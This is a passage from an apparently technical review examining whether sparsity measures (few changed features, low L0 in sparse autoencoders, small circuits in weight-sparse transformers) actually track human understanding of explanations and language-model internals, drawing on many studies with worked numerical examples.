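In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 online workers imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and chose between two sets of changes in 20 scenarios. They chose the set that changed fewer features about 69% of the time and the set with the smaller total change about 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the study suggests a moderate preference for fewer changes, although the researchers treat these figures as a failure of both measures. In each pair, the set with the larger total change was easier according to the researchers' estimates of how hard each feature is to change. People chose it only 36% of the time, so these poor estimates of effort predicted their choices worse than counting the changed features did.

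In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. The researchers used each person's choices in the first interview to estimate how hard they found it to change each feature. In the second, people chose the set of changes with the lower estimated difficulty for them over the set with the smaller unweighted change 80% of the time. This study did not test sparsity directly, but differences in personal difficulty can easily outweigh it. In the loan example, suppose the applicant finds income three times as hard to change as debt or loan term. The income-only explanation has a total difficulty of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the one with three changes has a total of 3 × 0.4 + 0.8 + 1 = 3. The three changes are better for anyone who finds income more than about 1.6 times as hard to change as the other two features.

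Participants also had limits on how large a change they would accept. The interviewers made one change larger step by step until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant would not consider a raise of more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. That person would reject the 50% raise in the income-only explanation, but could accept the 13% raise in the other.

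Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether people would prefer round numbers, which are easier to take in. Participants showed no such preference, choosing the round version 51% of the time. With only five features, reading the explanation may have been easy compared with carrying out the change. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited participants partly through student mailing lists and personal contacts.

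Choudhury and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. Tominaga and colleagues (2024) found that people's willingness to accept a set of changes did not correlate with its sparsity or total size. Warren and colleagues (2023) measured comprehension in over 330 people and found that counterfactuals helped them predict a system's output more accurately. Counterfactuals that changed only categorical features, such as employment type, were easier to interpret than ones that changed both categorical and numerical features.

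Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding ten others. Satisfaction depended most on whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to work. Complexity seemed largely independent of the other qualities, and the researchers suggest that more detail does not necessarily make people less satisfied.

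That conclusion needs care because of the rating scale. People rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as ideal. Satisfied responses clustered near 0, and dissatisfied ones were more common at both ends. If average satisfaction were 2 at each end and 5 in the middle, its correlation with complexity would be zero, even though satisfaction depended on complexity. An explanation can therefore dissatisfy people by being too simple as well as too complex. These ratings measure perceived complexity, not the number of features changed.

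## Sparse autoencoders: few active latents as a measure of interpretability

Counterfactual explanations change inputs that people can name, such as income or debt, but a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, have no such names. A single position in one of these lists, called a neuron, often responds to unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these mixtures into parts that people can label, called latents, and often judge the autoencoders by how few latents are active at once.

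### From mixed neurons to latents

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model has more concepts than neurons and represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, it is easy to identify from the values of both neurons. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning on its own. In a real model, several concepts are present at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, expect the activations at the token "Canada" to be a sum of directions for concepts such as "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

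A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list h, whose entries are the latents. The decoder has one direction for each latent, and it adds up the directions of the active ones to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form as

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

where the W's and b's are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

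‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activations the latents fail to capture. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero. Raising λ gives fewer active latents and a larger error. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, which sets L0 directly. One autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 reconstructs 768 activations from an average of 65 of its 25,000 latents.

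Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent and give it a label, such as "legal terms". *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains that L0 became the usual proxy for how well this labelling works because interpretability ratings are slow to collect and a training algorithm cannot optimise them directly.

Low L0 could help readers in two ways. It might make each latent purer, so that one label fits all the texts that activate it. It also shortens the list of latents a person must read to understand the model's activations at one token, which is why *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* favours a low value. But most of the evidence is about the purity of single latents.

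### Language models as readers

People cannot label thousands of latents for every new design, so researchers use language models to do it. In SAEBench, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new mix of activating and random texts activate the latent. The share of correct predictions is the automated interpretability score. This is a simulation test in which a language model takes the place of the human reader.

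A few small studies have compared language models with people on such tasks. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used sets of five short texts, four of which activate a latent, and the task was to find the one that does not. They did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across latents, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The task involves no written descriptions, so this strong agreement supports using language models as readers more than it supports the standard score.

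In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the standard procedure on 30 latents. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions of 40 latents, and a related automated score agreed with their pass-or-fail verdicts on more than 92% of them. These results are encouraging, but the three studies involved only a handful of people, several of whom were specialists.

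Scores for individual latents are much less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents after changing one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For the version of the score closest to SAEBench's, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93 in two language models when only the wording of the descriptions changed, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the random sample of texts changed. The ten best latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores over all latents hardly moved, so researchers can compare averages but cannot reliably identify the most interpretable latents from a single run.

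Different versions of the score can also give conflicting results for the same latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a latent that scored 0.97 when a language model judged whether highlighted words activated it, but only 0.19 when the model predicted how strongly each word did.

A high average interpretability score can also hide poorly interpretable latents among the most active ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that the latents with the largest share of total activation are less interpretable than the rest. In nearly all the GPT-2 autoencoders it examined, activation was more concentrated in a few latents when L0 was lower. Someone reading a shorter list of active latents may therefore depend more on those with the least reliable labels.

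### How the penalty makes a general latent miss cases

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found latents that seem to detect a general property, such as a word's first letter, but stay at zero for some words that have it. A more specific latent activates on those words instead. They call this feature absorption and show that the sparsity penalty causes it.

Suppose the activations for the word "short" are the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, s for "starts with S" and t for "short". Activations for other words beginning with S contain s but not t. Two latents can represent these activations in either of the following ways.

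| | Without absorption | With absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the general latent | s | s |
| Words that activate it | All S-words | All S-words except "short" |
| Direction of the specific latent | t | s + t |
| Words that activate it | "short" | "short" |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest possible error for "short" | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty at that error | 2λ | 1.41λ |

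The specific latent needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41) because s + t has length √2, while the decoder's directions all have length 1. Both versions can reproduce the activations exactly, and other words are unaffected, so absorption lowers the loss without reducing accuracy. This works because "short" always starts with S. If t could occur without s, the specific latent would sometimes add s when it was absent from the activations.

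Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When one of the rarer concepts occurred only with the common one, the common concept's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both. By the argument above, this reduces the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35.

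The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activates latent 1085 instead. The direction of latent 1085 contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as that of latent 6510, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

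Someone reading the active latents for "short" would find no mention of its first letter and could conclude that the model did not represent it. The list is one item shorter but misleads the reader about what the model computes. The automated interpretability score would probably miss many such gaps. If a latent for mammals stayed at zero for pigs, the description "mammals" would still correctly predict the latent's activity on nearly every test text, because randomly chosen texts rarely mention pigs.

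Absorption was more common in autoencoders with a lower L0 or more latents. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely activated on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and the reverse was true at high L0. The best balance came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the model's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones, though it varied by letter. The tests on real language models covered only spelling. The researchers counted only cases in which a single latent clearly took over and the general one was inactive, so they probably underestimated how common absorption is.

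### Two hundred autoencoders and an audit of their scores

Karvonen and colleagues looked for a good L0 across many tasks. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on two language models, using seven designs, about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Besides interpretability scores, reconstruction and absorption, their measures included the following:

- Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept, such as a review's sentiment.
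- RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as its language.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves related concepts intact.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off the latents for an unwanted clue, such as gender, stops a classifier from using it to guess someone's profession.

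No single L0 was best for everything, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They write that lower L0 "often helps human interpretability", but they used a language model to judge interpretability and did not test people's comprehension.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures from SAEBench, which David Chanin had also worked on. Chanin ran each measure repeatedly on the same autoencoder and tracked it during training. Where possible, Chanin also compared the measure with the true quality of autoencoders trained on synthetic data, for which the correct latents are known. The table shows these results beside the L0 values that each measure favoured in SAEBench.

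| Measure | L0 it favoured | Result of the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated interpretability | Often low | Repeatable on average; no test against known latents |
| Reconstruction | High | Best at telling autoencoders apart |
| Absorption | High | Not included |
| RAVEL | High, often above 400 | Main score repeatable; no test against known latents |
| TPP | High, often above 400 | Failed |
| SCR | Sometimes moderate | Failed |
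| Sparse probing | Sometimes moderate | A version with many more datasets was the most reliable measure |

TPP and SCR failed partly because both declined as training went on when 500 latents were switched off. Taken literally, this would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. SCR also tended to be lower for autoencoders closer to the truth when many latents were switched off.

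Average interpretability scores varied little between runs. Chanin calculates that a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise. This fits with the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found, since noise in individual latents largely averages out. But the score could not reliably distinguish four variants of one design. Chanin also could not check the score against known latents, because computing it requires real text and the synthetic data contain none.

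The audit weakens the case for an L0 between 50 and 150, because SCR was one of only two measures on which moderate values sometimes did best. Without TPP and SCR, the trade-off is mostly between interpretability scores, which are better at low L0, and reconstruction, RAVEL and absorption, which are better at high L0. Some compromise still makes sense, but there is little reason to trust those exact limits.

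Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not guarantee better results on other measures either. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn broad and specific latents at nested levels, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but had less absorption.

### Too low an L0 mixes concepts that occur together

Absorption requires one concept to imply another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an autoencoder with too few active latents also mixes concepts that merely tend to occur together.

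Suppose that half of the passages about doctors also mention hospitals, and that the directions for the two concepts are perpendicular and have length 1. The autoencoder is limited to one latent per passage. It could learn a pure "doctor" latent, with direction (1, 0), or a mixed "doctor" and "hospital" latent, with direction (0.8, 0.6).

| Squared error | Pure latent | Mixed latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
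| Passages about doctors only | 0 | 0.36 |
| Passages about doctors and hospitals | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For a passage with both concepts, the activations are (1, 1). The pure latent can produce only (1, 0), while the mixed latent at a strength of 1.4 produces (1.12, 0.84). Training therefore favours the mixed latent, even though it adds some "hospital" to passages unrelated to hospitals.

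The researchers tested this on artificial data with five concepts, of which two were present on average. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder from the correct latents with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from them. A larger test had 50 concepts, with about 11 present at a time. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct latents. On the usual plot of error against L0, the correct autoencoder would thus look worse than the incorrect one.

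Negative correlations cause a similar problem. Harry Potter rarely comes up in discussions of French poetry, so a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". No short label would describe that latent accurately.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, but it did less damage than too low an L0. In the larger test, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at 5. Autoencoders that started with too high an L0 learned the right latents once the researchers lowered it, but those that started too low did not fully recover when it was raised. A designer who is unsure of the right L0 should therefore probably start high.

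Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the L0 at which the latents' directions are least similar to one another, since latents that mix concepts have components in common. This method found the correct L0 in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it found coincided with the best results on sparse probing, which Chanin later found to be the most reliable of the measures tested in an audit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too low an L0. The evidence is indirect, because concepts are perpendicular directions in the artificial data but may not be in real models.

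If they are right, it is a mistake to choose L0 based on how many items a person can read. A designer could train the autoencoder with as many active latents as the model needs, then display only the strongest few. That would shorten the list without corrupting the latents, although the reader would still not know what the omitted ones contributed.

### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing autoencoders by description length. They compare autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and prefer the one whose latents take the fewest bits to transmit. An upper bound on the cost for one token is

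L0 × (B + log₂ D),

where D is the total number of latents, log₂ D is the cost of naming one of them, and B is the number of bits for its strength. Reaching the same error with a lower L0 usually requires more latents in total, so a sparser autoencoder can need a longer description.

For the GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits for each strength, the formula gives about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, but would lose less information, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of their variation. An autoencoder could instead have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but each latent would only record that a particular text had appeared. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this autoencoder, but the formula gives about 2,006, the sum of 7 and 1,999. The researchers seem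 to have multiplied these numbers instead of adding them. The corrected figure is still higher than the GPT-2 autoencoder's 1,405 bits, but by a much smaller margin.

The formula overstates the number of bits needed to name the active latents, because their order does not matter. Naming 32 active latents out of 16,384 takes log₂ of "16,384 choose 32", or about 330 bits. Naming 16 out of 1,048,576 takes about 276, so halving L0 in this way reduces the bits needed for naming by only a sixth. With 7 bits for each strength, the total falls from 554 bits to 388, or by 30%.

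The second autoencoder also has 64 times as many latents for people to learn. Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore this burden because a sender has to transmit the decoder only once. People can't spread the work of learning the latents over many texts as easily. At one minute per latent, learning 16,384 labels would take about 273 hours, and learning 1,048,576 would take about 17,500 hours. A reader could look up only the latents that appear, but each latent will usually appear less often in the larger set.

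Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with equal error. Those with very low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those with high L0 learned small fragments. An intermediate L0 gave the shortest description, with latents that resembled pen strokes and could be part of several digits. Strokes seem a more natural way to describe handwriting, but this was the researchers' own impression, and they did not ask other people to use the latents.

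Description length can also discourage unnecessary latents that minimising L0 would encourage. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. With one latent for each, the average L0 is 0.20, and transmitting which latents are active takes 0.938 bits. Adding a third latent for "A and B together" lowers L0 to 0.19 but increases the number of bits to 0.954.

Absorption is harder to prevent. Suppose that 20% of inputs mention animals and that a quarter of those mention birds.

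| Latents | How the sender codes them | L0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Animal" and "bird" | Separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird" | Separately | 0.20 | 0.896 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.25 | 0.884 |

If the sender codes each latent separately, the version with absorption has a lower L0 and also takes fewer bits. The version with a complete "animal" latent is shortest only if the code uses the fact that every bird is an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest autoencoders with this kind of hierarchy, but replacing L0 with a count of bits would not be enough to solve the problem.

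### Do lower L0 and higher scores make latents more useful?

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) increased the total number of active latents without making individual latents harder to describe. They combined eight autoencoders in two ways. In "naive bagging", the eight differ only in their starting weights, and the ensemble averages their outputs. In "boosting", each new autoencoder learns to reconstruct the error that the previous ones left. The table shows average interpretability scores for three language models.

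| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One autoencoder | 0.690 | 0.840 | 0.803 |
| Eight, naive bagging | 0.738 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Eight, boosting | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.814 |

Scores stayed about the same or improved, although bagging makes roughly eight times as many latents active at once. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that the total L0 of an ensemble is not a reliable proxy for interpretability. This conclusion is fair for single latents, but the score tests one latent at a time, so it could not measure the extra work of reading all the active latents for a token. With bagging, many of those latents would also be near-duplicates.

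Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether interpretability scores predict success at steering. To steer a model, researchers strengthen a latent, such as one for cake, so that the model writes more about that concept. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. Another language model rated the steered text for presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the user's instruction.

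Autoencoders with higher interpretability scores tended to be better for steering, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.30). If there were no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation depended on L0.

| Approximate L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

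Each column is based on only 15 autoencoders, and only the value at 50 differs significantly from zero. Interpretability scores may therefore be a useful guide to steering for sparse autoencoders with low L0, but there is no evidence that they are useful for those with hundreds of active latents.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when strengthened. Steering improved in all three models, and in Gemma-2-2B the average score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. The percentage improvement was unrelated to interpretability (tau −0.07). The abstract's claim that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes is too strong, because the researchers didn't compare interpretability with the final steering score. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the most interpretable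 autoencoders could improve the least and still steer best.

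## Language models built or decomposed to have few working parts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a language model's activations without changing the model. Researchers have also tried to simplify the model's own working parts, either by training it with few connections or few active neurons, or by splitting a trained model's weights into pieces and finding the few that matter for each input.

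In much of this work, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of network parts that are enough to produce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right quotation mark. To find a circuit, they switch off the other parts and check that the behaviour remains. A small circuit gives a person less to study, so researchers use circuit size as another proxy for understanding.

### Training with most weights at zero

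In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons and the channels that carry information between layers, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. They measured interpretability by the number of edges in the circuit,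 averaged over the tasks.

By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, predicts whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The "quote detector" is positive for an opening mark of either kind, and the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there to the current position.

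For example, if the detector gives the opening quotation mark an attention score of 6 and ten other tokens a score of 0, softmax gives the opening mark a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 0.98. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines the closing mark.

A second circuit chooses between "]" and "]]" to close a list. One attention head averages an "open bracket detector" over all the tokens so far, and a high average makes a later head favor "]]", which closes a list inside another list. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with "]", and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

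That prediction is the study's best evidence of comprehension because it concerned a case where the model was wrong. Anyone who knows Python could predict the model's correct answers without studying the circuit. But only the researchers made predictions like this one, and they had spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

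The parts of a small circuit can also do many other things. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges. Circuit size therefore measures how much a person must study to explain one chosen behaviour, which may be far less than they would have to study to explain everything those parts do.

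At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to reach the capabilities of the leading models.

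They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between the two models' activations. Changing the quote type in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quotation mark after a double one. This is a promising way to study ordinary models, but they tested it on only two tasks.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

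In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full model computes.

Choosing which parts of a model to remove can apparently create a behaviour as well as reveal one. One check used a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

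Another check used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every sentence used in the search had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that almost always failed on those same-gender sentences, so a person who studied one of these circuits would get a short, clear but wrong account of the model.

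Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. With averages, the circuit for the "he" or "she" task would have had about 100 nodes, and Drori suspects that such larger circuits would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be less affected. Drori regards the results as evidence against the search method, not against sparse training, and warns researchers not to pursue small circuits and low loss alone.

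### Describing one weight at a time

A search for circuits starts from a behaviour that someone has chosen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead whether a short description can state when a single weight matters, whatever the task. They tested each weight in four steps:

1. They set the weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most.
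2. They showed these passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions.
3. They scored the candidates and kept the best one.
4. They scored that description again on new text.

The score depends on how much of the weight's effect the description accounts for. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L₂ the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies. Then

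recovery = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ − L₀).

The "inverse" is the same fraction, but with the weight restored only where the description does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. Descriptions that apply to more than half of the text are disqualified.

For one weight in Gao's model, the description was that the current word is "import" or "from". This description recovered 100% of the effect and its opposite recovered 0%, so it scored 1. A description that applied to a random 30% of the text would recover about 30% of the effect, and its opposite about 70%, for a score of 0.3. Random descriptions therefore score no more than about 0.5.

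In the strictest version of the test, a weight's average score over ten new text samples had to be at least 0.75 and clearly above a "not interpretable" baseline, given the variation between samples. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Strictest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
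| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. In the sparse models, removing some weights had a large effect on the loss, and about a quarter of those weights passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any such weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

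Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also write that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations, if zero weights are counted. This adds little, because when 99% of the weights are zero, 99% would count as explained even if every description failed. A pass rate of 15% for the rest raises the total only to 99.15%.

Using other language models instead of Gemini to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the rates were always higher for sparse models than for dense ones. The descriptions of sparse and dense models' weights were similar in length, so length doesn't explain the gap.

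Too strict a limit on the length of descriptions can make an explainable weight look impossible to explain. For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best score was −0.98 when the description could mention only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also mention the previous eight tokens.

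A short label can also leave out most of how a part works. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" fairly summarizes when the neuron is active, but doesn't explain how its inputs activate it. Similarly, the weight descriptions state when a weight matters but not what it computes.

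### Keeping few neurons active

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer but keeps only the eight strongest active at each token.

The researchers computed automated interpretability scores for 100 neurons from each model. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the neuron descriptions and tested them on 20 new passages per neuron. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy.

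| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o-mini sorted about 17 of 20 passages correctly for the sparse model and 13 for the dense model of equal width, compared with 10 expected from guessing. Increasing the width alone helped somewhat, but limiting the number of active neurons helped about twice as much.

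The researchers also looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. "Eat" kept 95% of that probability when they switched off all but 11 neurons, but it still kept 20% when they switched off only those 11, so the 11 neurons are not the whole explanation. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that met the same 95% standard, and the median size was 12.

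This kind of sparsity seems to take far fewer resources than removing connections, since the sparse model needed only eight times as many neurons as a dense one with the same loss. But the model is tiny, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its neurons mostly respond to surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions. Neurons for abstract reasoning might be harder to describe.

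Small circuits may not require special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits described using an ordinary language model's neurons are as sparse as those described using sparse autoencoders. But the low scores of Korznikov's dense models suggest that a short list of such neurons could still be hard to understand if the individual neurons have no simple labels.

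### What the judges could show

None of these studies tested their explanations on people outside the research team.

| Study | Who wrote the descriptions | How they were tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers' own experiments on three circuits |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Gemini 3 Flash | Changes in the loss of the model under study |
| Korznikov and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini's predictions; the researchers also inspected 20 neurons |

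In the *Sparse Transformer* study, sparsity and the automated score are both proxies for human understanding. They agree, which shows that a language model can use a short description to predict when a neuron is active, and that its predictions are better for sparse models. Small comparisons between people and language models in sparse autoencoder research suggest that people might predict this about as well.

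The score is much weaker evidence of whether people would understand a circuit. They would have to combine the descriptions of 11 neurons and work out what the model will predict. The hunger example couldn't test this, because almost anyone would guess "eat" without seeing the circuit. A better experiment would use prompts on which the model makes surprising mistakes, and compare readers who see the circuit with readers who see random neurons or nothing.

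In the test of single weights, a description passes only if it matches the weight's measured effect on the model. A persuasive but false description would therefore fail, whereas a language model acting as a judge might accept it. But the test checks only one aspect of faithfulness, and a reader may find a correct Python function hard to use.

### Short lists of parameters, long computations

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for simple parts in an already trained dense model with 67 million parameters. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations and adds another pattern to the output. A second network learns which pieces matter for each token, and training rewards it for marking as few as possible.

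Sparsity alone would allow a lookup table with a separate piece for every training text, like the autoencoder with one latent for every possible text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is left on, including combinations an adversary picks to change the output as much as possible. The lookup table would fail this test because the pieces made for other texts would alter the output.

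The result is only partly faithful. Keeping only the pieces above a low threshold of importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.95, about the level it had reached after 11% of its training. The output changed moderately when the adversary had 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, but drastically when it had 160. A language model rated the pieces about as coherent as the units from two established methods.

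According to Bushnaq and colleagues, even with a perfect decomposition, a short description of the parameters that a model uses on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of what it computes with them. Two models could each use three pieces, whose outputs a, b and c all equal 1, but combine them differently. The first might add the outputs, while the second computes max(0, a + b + c − 2), which is positive only if all three are present.

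| | Adding | All three needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 3 | 1 |
| Output without one piece | 2 | 0 |
| Output without two pieces | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of a small change in any piece, per unit | 1 | 1 |

Both models have the same number of pieces. An attribution graph, which shows how strongly each part influences the next, would also be the same for both if it used the effects in the last row. But a reader could consider the first model's pieces one at a time and would have to consider the second model's pieces together. Halford's experiments with bar graphs showed that people find this much harder.

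Bushnaq and colleagues used such graphs and acknowledged that nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Gao's circuits come closer to a full explanation because one can run them and get an answer, but counting their edges also ignores what each node does with its inputs.

### The conjecture that people can understand the parts

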